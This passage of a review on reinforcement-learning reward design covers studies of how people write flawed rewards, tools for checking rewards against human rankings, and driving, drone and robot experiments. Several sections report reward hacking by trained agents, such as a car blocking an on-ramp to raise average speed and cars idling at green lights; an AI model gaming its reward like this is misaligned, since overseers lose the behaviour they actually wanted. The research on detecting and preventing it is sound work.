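| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46–57% |

A reward that worked better than another at one discount factor was thus only slightly more likely than not to work better at a different one. The comparisons between algorithms used Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Because neural networks take longer to train, Booth and colleagues tested only 107 rewards in these comparisons, all written by people in the study described below.

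Some rewards scored very differently when the discount factor or learning algorithm changed. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99, over 1,000 further runs at each. Another, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so chance explains only part of the first gap.

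With ten agents per reward, two rewards of similar quality can also easily swap ranks by chance, which pushes tau towards zero even if nothing else has changed. The discount factor helps determine which policy is best, so a reward that fails after it changes may now describe a different task, and not just be harder to learn from. Booth and colleagues include the discount factor because practitioners usually choose it to make learning work. The learning rate does not affect which policy is best, and the results for it were about as bad.

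### Thirty people and one small grid

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and the designers of the ten best agents won a small bonus. Participants counted as experts if they had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a class that covered it in depth. All but one were students, including seven undergraduates, so engineers with years of practice might do better. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

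The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so poor training could not explain a failure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the same performance as the true objective, but only 47% did when food and water were as far apart as possible. The participants knew that the positions would vary, so more than half had written a reward that failed in some version of the task they were trying to describe.

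Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true objective, [0, 0, 1, 1], yet 97% of participants added hints. At least in this study, then, failed learning was not the reason people added them.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. In 68% of cases, an earlier reward produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the final one with at least one algorithm. That threshold is fairly low, since it equals four steps per 200-step episode over 5,000 episodes. Some gaps were much larger. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is roughly the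 first multiplied by 100. Such scaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can evidently ruin learning in a neural network.

### Forgetting that rewards add up

The recordings show how participants arrived at invalid rewards. Most (83%) scored each of the four states separately by how good it was. P25 judged being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state and set it to 1, judged being both the worst and set it to −1, and considered avoiding thirst better than avoiding hunger. The best policy under the resulting reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], is to stand at the water and drink forever.

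Each number looks reasonable by itself, so the fault appears only when one adds them up. In the hardest four-by-four layout, food and water are nine steps apart. With a 10% chance of thirst per step, an agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty spends nine steps on average neither hungry nor thirsty, earning 9. It then loses 0.35 in one step fed but thirsty, and 9 more walking the nine steps back to the water hungry and thirsty. The total is −0.35. If it had spent those 19 steps drinking at the water, it would have been hungry but never thirsty, and earned 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. The walk to the food can't make up the difference, because it earns at most 0.3 per step, the same as staying at the water.

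The table shows the same calculation for other rewards, without discounting. Accounting for trips cut short by thirst doesn't change which option is better in any row.

| Reward | Steps between food and water | Eating, then walking back | Same time at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective [0, 0, 1, 1] | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| P25's reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 9 | −0.35 | 5.7 |
| Same order of states [−1, −0.9, −0.95, 1] | 9 | −0.95 | −17.1 |
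| P23's reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 3 | 9.35 | 6.5 |
| P23's reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 9 | 9.05 | 9.5 |

The third reward ranks the four states in the same order as P25 did, but it makes the trip to the food worthwhile. Ranking the states correctly is not enough, because the agent compares whole sequences of states. The best behaviour also depends on the gaps between the reward values and on how long the agent stays in each state.

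P23's reward works when food and water are three steps apart but fails under the same rules when they are nine steps apart. A designer who tested it only on the three-step layout would have had no reason to change it. Booth and colleagues take this as support for methods that treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete specification. Only 30% of participants mentioned reward accumulation, but P23 had noticed the danger, remarking that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would rather collect it at the water than look for food.

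Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, as does Knox. The first specifies only the task, and the second adds hints to help the agent learn. The designer plots both returns during training. If the second return keeps rising while the first stalls or falls, the hints are probably the problem. Knox also advises choosing a first version whose return has a plain meaning. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the goal gives a return equal to minus the time taken. The corridor reward of +1 for each step towards the goal, which the agent could collect by shuttling back and forth, gives a return with no such meaning.

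### Checking a reward against people's rankings

People who can't put a number on a drive can often say which of two drives was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to score a reward before anyone trains on it. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is Kendall's tau between a person's ranking of some trajectories, meaning recorded sequences of behaviour, and the ranking by return:

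coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option, driving with a 10% chance of crashing, returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient counts disagreements but doesn't weigh how serious they are, so it can be fairly high even for a reward that favours the risky drive over staying parked. A designer still has to check which pairs the rankings disagree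 on.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The person has to rank a varied set of trajectories, because a flaw in how the reward scores some behaviour can't affect the coefficient if no trajectory contains that behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200, but a task with more kinds of behaviour may need more than 12.

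Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again on Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which they understood to be an expert's, and repeatedly chose the better of two rewards. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Seeing each reward's coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They also took roughly half as long, though with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

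The test favoured the coefficient. The researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the true objective, so the coefficient nearly revealed the answer to participants. The comparison left out the mistakes a real expert would make and the time they would need to do the ranking. Three participants chose correctly every time without help.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a more realistic task in a January 2026 sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to choose the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's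 rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

The difference is large but comes from very few people. The second group's average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20, which with five people means that one reward landed the craft nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful reward would have doubled the average. If the effect is real, it is a little surprising, because the coefficient only summarised returns that both groups could already see. People may find it easier to improve a single score than a screen of 30 numbers.

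The coefficient hardly shortened the work. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it, so Muslimani and colleagues next had a program choose the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays flat in between, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, replaces the +1 or −1 for each pair with

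y · tanh(α · (G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the value changes around a tie. Because tanh levels off, a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on further training. This helps if the person made a mistake on that pair, although it also means that training may give up on a correct judgement that is hard to fit.

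On Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned weights landed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences, a difference that could be due to chance. The game's own hand-written reward reached 100%. The results were clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. When Soft-TAC was trained on preferences for shorter lap times, it raised the weight on progress from the default of 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. In races against other cars, training on preferences for aggressive driving reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. The cars then hit their opponents more often than under the default reward but did not finish significantly higher.

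## Controlled experiments: what stronger agents and more training do to a flawed reward

An audit can show that a reward function ranks a crash above staying parked, but not how a car trained on it will behave. To find out, researchers keep the flawed reward fixed and change the learner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, trained agents on them, and scored the agents with a true reward not used in training.

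Three of the four simulators cover traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused these three tasks to test their penalty. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. Some proxies measure the right things but weight them wrongly. Others measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measure in only one place.

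| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type of flaw | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Place | Yes | Yes |
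| Pandemic | Penalises illness too little | Weight | No | – |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly changed the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. This happened in one of the four cases with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong measures. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, because a reward with a slightly wrong weight still penalises the agent somewhat for the damage it does, while a reward that omits the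 damaged quantity gives no penalty.

They also varied three other aspects of capability. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky flying too little, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had not caused this drop, so the count of five might have been higher if they had tested every proxy in every way. In traffic, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more random testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. The proxy reward stayed about the same in the traffic and pandemic experiments, so these are weaker evidence that better optimisation of the proxy causes the harm.

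### A car that never merges

In the clearest case, which Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced, the reward was average speed, used as a proxy for short commutes. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their car on the on-ramp and keep it there, blocking the ramp.

A car that stops on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 keep going at 25 metres per second, and the average, including the stationary car, is 23.8. Over one kilometre, merging gives everyone a journey of about 45 seconds. If the car instead waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the average journey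 is 67 seconds. The stationary car lowers the average speed by only its own small share, however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing.

Behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no warning of the change. The small network that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy in this task had a single layer of four units, so we can infer little from the experiment about where a shift would occur in a modern driving system.

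Some of the other failures are less clear than a car stuck on a ramp, because they depend on what one accepts as the true objective. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the public can see an emergency. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Another patient might well prefer what the larger networks did.

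### What later work added

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. They ran each policy 30 times and found that proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when reward hacking occurred. Only average speed in the merging task correlated negatively with the true reward. A designer can therefore check that the proxy tracks success in ordinary runs and still get a harmful policy.

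The later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that training on such proxies alone does harm. They also compared the proxy and true rewards state by state and found that the correlation broke down once training had optimised the proxy. Pan and colleagues had found it lower after training but still high. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found, however, that correcting the proxy on the same family of tasks took far fewer comparisons between pairs of runs than learning a reward from scratch, which suggests that the proxies were wrong mainly in a few places. A simulated judge with access to the true reward made the comparisons. These studies tested remedies rather than network sizes, so the evidence for sudden shifts still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

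If shifts come without warning, a designer might still try to detect them afterwards. Pan and colleagues took a small network with acceptable behaviour as a trusted policy and flagged any policy whose actions differed too much from it. They reported results for three such detectors on five tasks, scoring each by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Evidently, a difference in actions alone doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse than the trusted one.

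### Screening experience before learning from it

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) moved the check into training. Many learning programs store every step and its reward in memory, then train on random samples from it. The new method screens surprising steps before storing them.

The program starts with data that contain no reward hacking. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and a value function, which estimates the return from there on. When a new step brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the program copies its networks twice. It trains one copy with the new step in memory and the other without it, for the same number of updates. Then it runs both resulting policies for n steps and scores them:

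score = r̂₀ + γ·r̂₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·r̂_(n−1) + γ^n·Q̂

Each r̂ is a reward predicted by the current reward model, and Q̂ is the current estimate of the return after step n. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and restarts the episode.

In one test, a simulated arm had to reach targets that appeared in random places. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden "button", a small region that gave 50 points if the arm's tip stayed there for 15 consecutive steps. They used random movement for the clean starting data because it almost never triggered the button. An ordinary learner found the button when a target appeared on top of it, and from then on it moved to the button. Under the new method, the copy that learned from the 50-point step also moved to the button. But the reward model had not been trained on the bonus, so it gave this copy a low score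 for missing its targets.

Two running tasks simulated faulty sensors. A four-legged robot received a false bonus for striking the ground hard at speed, and a two-legged robot received one for running with its front end close to the ground. On all three tasks, over ten training runs each, learners with the check performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. With the check, training took 1.8 times as long for the arm, and 3.0 and 4.2 times as long for the two runners.

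If each policy's score is within ε of its true return, the check is guaranteed to reject any step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never to reject a step that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because, at worst, the score is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. However, a designer can't measure ε without the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues found that a simpler method did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without the check. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including the arm and both runners, so most of the protection in those three tasks seems to have come from the clean data. But in a grid world where a supervisor who punishes a shortcut is present only half the time, the agent hacked the reward when it learned from the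 frozen model and did not when it learned with the check. The frozen model was also slightly less reliable in the running tasks, and in one run the four-legged robot exploited the model's errors.

For the arm and the runners, the program scored the copies in the true simulator, but a physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings instead. More fundamentally, the check protects whatever the reward model has already learned, including its flaws. In Opryshko and colleagues' example of the boat race, a reward model that has learned that hitting targets is good will give a high score to a boat that circles to hit them forever, so a flaw in the everyday reward has to be fixed in the reward itself.

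### Paying only for the route

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tried this for driving by comparing two reward functions in the CARLA simulator. The first came from Roach, a widely used driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules compute these desired values, so the car earns the most reward by following the rules, even where they are poor. For example, a route planner decides in advance where the car should change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle blocks the lane change, the car has to stop on the motorway and wait, but it often changed lanes anyway and crashed.

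The CaRL reward pays only for progress along the route:

r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in this step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when the car drives well. The speeding factor falls steadily to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. Driving on the pavement or the wrong side of the road sets a factor to 0. If a one-second forecast shows the car hitting something, a factor of 0.5 applies for the next 500 steps. Jerky driving has a milder penalty of the same kind. Serious infractions, such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

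On a one-kilometre route, a car that covers one metre in a step earns 0.1 points. It earns 0.05 if it is 4 km/h over the speed limit, and 0.025 if it is also on course for a collision. If it crashes halfway, it forfeits the remaining 50 points and loses 1 more.

Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a reward that specifies what to do and not how to do it, which is mostly right. The exception is a soft penalty that falls from 1 in the middle of the lane to 0 on the lane marking. Knox and colleagues would probably call this penalty a hint, and it discourages the car from giving a cyclist room. Without it, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes. The reward measures the outcome, but it isn't sparse, because the car receives some of it at every step that makes progress.

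### Waiting at a green light

Under the Roach reward, some cars learned to stop at traffic lights and stay stopped when they turned green. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green phase loses a little reward, then collects more as soon as the light turns red again.

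A car that drives perfectly earns the full speed reward too, but a beginner crashes, and a crash ends all further rewards. Suppose the speed term pays 1 point per step, the light is red 90% of the time, and waiting at green pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 points. If the car drives at the right speed but has a probability c of crashing at each step, driving is worth

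1 / (1 − 0.99·(1 − c))

This exceeds 90 only if c is below about 0.0011. At ten steps per second, the car would have to drive for about 90 seconds between crashes for driving to be the better choice, and a car that stays at the lights gets little practice at driving.

Many training runs eventually got past this stage, but the cars still slowed as they approached green lights, presumably because this improved their chance of meeting a red one. Under the CaRL reward, a stationary car earns nothing, and no behaviour can earn more than 100 points in total.

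### When larger batches helped and when they hurt

Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with PPO, a standard algorithm that computes each network update by averaging over a batch of experience. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, which makes long training practical. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, minus deductions for infractions. A perfect score is 100. Each figure averages five training runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation between them.

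| Reward | Batch of 256 steps | Batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed hints in the Roach reward helped when batches were small, but with larger batches the Roach score collapsed while the CaRL score nearly doubled. In Booth and colleagues' terms, the Roach reward was overfitted to its original set-up.

The collapse happened because the cars didn't drive on many routes, not because of green lights. Staying still earned good rewards for position and orientation but poor ones for speed. Good driving would have earned more, so this was a failure to learn and not reward hacking. The car on the ramp was different because its proxy reward went up. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small batches make the updates noisy, and that the noise helps training escape from a mediocre behaviour that every small change makes worse. Another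 possible explanation is that the cars had too few updates, since batches four times as large allow only a quarter as many for the same amount of driving. By the end of training the cars were starting to accelerate but could not yet steer, so some of them might have learned to drive with longer training.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained on the CaRL reward for 300 million steps with batches of 16,384, which took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. This run scored 64, up from 31 in their comparable run with 10 million steps. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but after far less training, so the reward alone doesn't explain the 42-point gap. A rule-based planner still did best, with 73. All these planners received the exact positions of the vehicles around them, but the rule-based one also received the type of dangerous situation ahead and had special rules for some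 types.

Results from a second simulator, nuPlan, complicate the case against adding reward terms together. Its benchmark score is itself partly a weighted sum of progress, safety margin, speed and comfort. When Jaeger and colleagues added these terms in the benchmark's proportions and doubled the training, the score in traffic that reacts to the car rose from 90.6 to 93.1, slightly above the best rule-based planner's 92.1. The same kind of reward did worse in CARLA, because a car that never moves gets full marks for speed, comfort and safety margin. In nuPlan, cars start at the speed of a human driver and other traffic may hit them if they stop, so they soon learn not to stand still. A weighted sum can therefore work well when it matches the true objective and the environment makes it hard to do nothing.

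Jaeger and colleagues also had to change the simple reward for nuPlan, where each episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. A car that had finished had no more reward to lose, and training produced aggressive driving that was less careful about collisions. They therefore assigned 60 of the 100 available points to surviving until the end of the episode.

### Outcomes or hints

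Both sides of the practical dispute can cite these results. People who prefer outcome rewards can point to the green lights and the score of 64. Those who prefer hints can point out that the Roach reward did better at the smaller batch size, and that the simple reward needed 300 million steps to reach its best score. That many steps may take a week in a simulator, but would take almost a year on a physical robot taking ten steps a second.

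Shaping rewards that do no harm may only speed up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received a reward based on the direction and size of each turn, and the other received −1 per step and 100 at the end. The second version learned more slowly but reached the same performance over five training runs. This task has no walls or traffic to avoid, so an agent has less reason to move away from its goal.

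Racing drones are a harder test. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that they are usually trained with a large reward for progress, a large penalty for crashing and a bonus for success, but that there is no systematic guideline for designing such rewards. *SkyDreamer* (2025), for instance, includes a progress reward specifically to speed up training. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio compared a progress reward, equal to the reduction in straight-line distance to the next gate at each step, with a reward given mainly for passing gates and completing laps. They trained one drone at a time on two tracks, with and without obstacles, and tested each policy in 50 runs of three laps.

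| Track | Progress reward: runs completed | Gate and lap reward: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex track | 98% | 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the clear tracks, the progress reward cut lap times by 10% to 12%. With obstacles it failed completely, because Pasumarti and colleagues had placed the obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it. They blame the progress reward for discouraging this. However, the reward works almost like potential-based shaping, in which a drone regains the reward it loses on a detour, so going round the obstacle probably still gives the higher return over a lap. More likely, the drone loses reward in the first part of every detour, and training never gets as far as the second part, where the drone would regain it.

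The gate reward alone didn't solve the complex track either. Pasumarti and colleagues got further by training two drones against each other, with 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. In simulation, this policy won an average of 91% of races across all four tracks against the alternatives, including a policy trained in competition with rewards for progress and overtaking. It learned to block its opponent and to fly more cautiously once the opponent had crashed, although the reward had no term for either behaviour. Training against an opponent that keeps improving may provide the gradual increase in difficulty that a sparse reward lacks.

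They also flew the policies on real 32-gram drones. Simulated and real speed differed by 0.43 metres per second for the competitive policy and by 0.76 for the one trained alone on progress. The competitive policy also crashed less often, but each pairing raced only three times. On the figure of eight, the two policies had the same average win rate, because the competitive one crashed in all three races against an erratic opponent unlike any it had trained with.

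Similar comparisons for legged robots are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that robots learning parkour from a "sparse" reward needed to master easier courses first, while dense rewards for robot arms made it harder for one network to estimate returns across many tasks. This is not a direct comparison of the rewards, because the tasks also differ. The parkour reward also includes a term at every step for speed towards the next waypoint, which is close to what Pasumarti and colleagues call dense. Their sparse reward is given at every gate, though under a strict definition it would be given only at the finish.

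How a reward measures progress may matter more than whether it is called a progress reward. CaRL rewards progress along a route that the car can drive, so following a bend earns reward even while it takes the car further from its destination. The drones' reward measured progress in a straight line, through the obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues accept that planning a path around fixed obstacles and rewarding progress along it could solve the problem, but point out that this would fail on a track where the obstacles move.

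## Collision penalties: too small, too large, or different in every environment

Even a designer who rewards only outcomes has to deal with collisions, because a collision is an outcome. The hard part is choosing the size of the penalty. Suppose arriving pays G, crashing costs C and ends the episode, and standing still pays 0. If the robot has a probability q of crashing on the way, setting out returns on average

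(1 − q)·G − q·C

This is above zero, and setting out is better than standing still, whenever

q < G/(G + C)

The reward function's indifference point is the crash probability at which the two options are equal. With G = 20, the indifference point is 50% for a penalty of 20 and about 2% for a penalty of 1,000.

A penalty of 20 looks far too small, because a robot that sets out with a 40% chance of hitting something is useless. But an untrained robot crashes on most of its attempts. Under a penalty of 1,000, standing still is the better choice until its crash rate falls below 2%, which won't happen without practice. This effect led Freitag and colleagues to drop their collision penalty.

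### Crashing as a way out

A designer who finds the robot standing still may add a small penalty per step to get it moving. At 0.1 points per step, the robot loses 30 points over a 300-step episode whether it stands still or searches for the goal without finding it. Crashing ends the episode with a collision penalty of 20 points, so a robot that can't yet find its goal scores best by driving straight into a wall.

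A collision penalty above 30 removes this incentive, and discounting may also remove it. At γ = 0.99, the step costs over 300 steps add up to only 9.5 points, so an early crash, with its penalty of 20, is again the worst option. Designers therefore have to choose the penalty, step cost, time limit and discount factor together.

A collision that ends the episode lowers the robot's return by C + V, where C is the collision penalty and V is the return the robot expected from continuing. If C is 20, a skilled robot that expects another 15 points loses 35 by crashing, while a beginner that expects to lose another 30 gains 10. The same penalty therefore deters a beginner less than a skilled robot, even though the beginner has more to learn about avoiding collisions.

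*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both failures in a simulated hallway wide enough for only one agent at a time. A robot that met another agent coming the other way had to back out, losing progress reward the whole time. When the collision penalty was too small, the robot crashed to escape the accumulating losses. When the penalty was too large, the area the robot avoided around the walls covered the whole hallway, so it never went in.

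Their fix was to give the robot a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it survived. This removes the reason to crash, but it also means that steps away from the goal are no longer penalised, while steps towards it are still rewarded. The bicycle agent learned to ride in circles for the same reason. The large terminal reward in their set-up may have prevented that. Sun and colleagues offer these points as practical advice and give no measurements for different penalties.

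### Why one penalty produces different caution in different places

*DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents a reward function for a robot moving through dense crowds. The robot receives 20 for reaching the goal and 2.5 for each metre of progress, and loses 20 for a collision. The table applies the indifference formula to these three terms, assuming that a collision ends the episode and ignoring discounting.

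| Route | Total for arriving | Crash probability tolerated, if crashes happen at the start | Tolerated, if crashes happen halfway | Penalty needed to tolerate only 1%, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 30 | 60% | 67% | 2,970 |
| 10 m | 45 | 69% | 86% | 4,455 |
| 40 m | 120 | 86% | 100% | 11,880 |

The longer the route, the higher the collision risk the robot will accept to set out on it. On any route over 16 metres, it gets more reward by crashing halfway than by staying still, because the reward for the first 8 metres offsets the collision penalty. The full reward also gives 10 for each intermediate waypoint, and a single waypoint raises the first figure for the 4-metre route from 60% to 67%.

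With a sparse reward, the robot instead tolerates less risk when the goal is farther away. If it receives only the 20 points for arriving, and the goal is 200 steps away at γ = 0.99, those points are worth 2.7 at the start. The robot then tolerates a 12% risk of crashing immediately, compared with 50% for a goal right next to it.

Standing still is not always the alternative, however. Often the robot can choose between a risky shortcut and a safe detour that costs D points in extra time. The shortcut is better only if

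q < D/(G + C)

G now appears only in the denominator, so a larger reward for arriving makes the robot more careful. If the detour loses the robot 5 points, the robot tolerates a 10% risk on the 4-metre route and 3.6% on the 40-metre route. In a building where the detour is four times as long, both figures are four times as high. The distance to the goal and the length of the detours affect the robot's caution as much as the penalty does, and both vary between buildings.

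### Published driving rewards compared with human drivers

Knox and colleagues used indifference points to find out how much crashing nine of the published driving rewards would accept. The seven that rank a crash halfway above staying parked have no meaningful limit. To compare the rewards with human drivers, they converted the success probability p at the indifference point into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

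The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. Suppose a 1-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a collision deducts 100. A crash halfway returns −50, so p is one third and the agent breaks even at one collision per kilometre. Raising the break-even point to one collision per 100,000 kilometres would require a penalty of 10 million points.

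Knox and colleagues based their human figures on collisions reported to the police in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 travel the fewest kilometres per collision of any age group. To get a figure for drunk drivers of that age, the researchers used an estimate that being over the legal alcohol limit multiplies the risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

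The 2,000-fold gap is so large that it matters little that the human figures are rough, or that one of the rewards was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A more serious objection is that these rewards were for training, and a penalty large enough to match human standards might teach a car early in training never to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for training depends on how well the car currently drives, but the definition of the task shouldn't. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

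### What happened when researchers changed the penalty

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (*OptLayer*, 2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if there was a collision. At each step, the arm lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target and earned 2 points if it was within 3 centimetres. They tried four collision penalties, with three training runs of 15,000 episodes for each.

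| Penalty | Equivalent time at the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 steps | Never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | 50 steps | Similar reward to a penalty of 200, with twice the collisions |
| 200 | 100 steps | Similar reward to a penalty of 100, with half the collisions |
| 1,000 | 500 steps | Fewer collisions, but stayed near the start and ignored targets |

The middle column, calculated from the paper's reward function, explains much of the outcome. The smallest penalty is a twentieth of the 400 points available at the target, so the arm could still earn a high reward by rushing there and sometimes hitting the obstacle. The largest penalty is more than the arm could earn in a whole episode. A designer who tried only 20 and 200, a tenfold difference, would see complete failure with the first and reasonable success with the second.

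A much smaller penalty worked for a robot that could already navigate. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to control robots of many shapes, using a million randomly generated bodies in simulated homes. The policy first imitated an expert planner that kept away from obstacles, then trained with reinforcement learning. It received 10 points for success and lost 0.01 per step. The researchers tested the policy with and without a 0.1 penalty for collisions, on 2,000 new bodies in 2,000 scenes.

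| | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |

The penalty nearly halved the collision rate. Success fell by 1.3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The penalty for one collision equalled the penalty for ten extra steps, which is enough to make a slightly wider path worthwhile. But a robot would need 100 collisions to lose what it gained by succeeding, so the penalty gave it no reason to stay still. About 40% of episodes still included a collision, which would be too many for most real homes.

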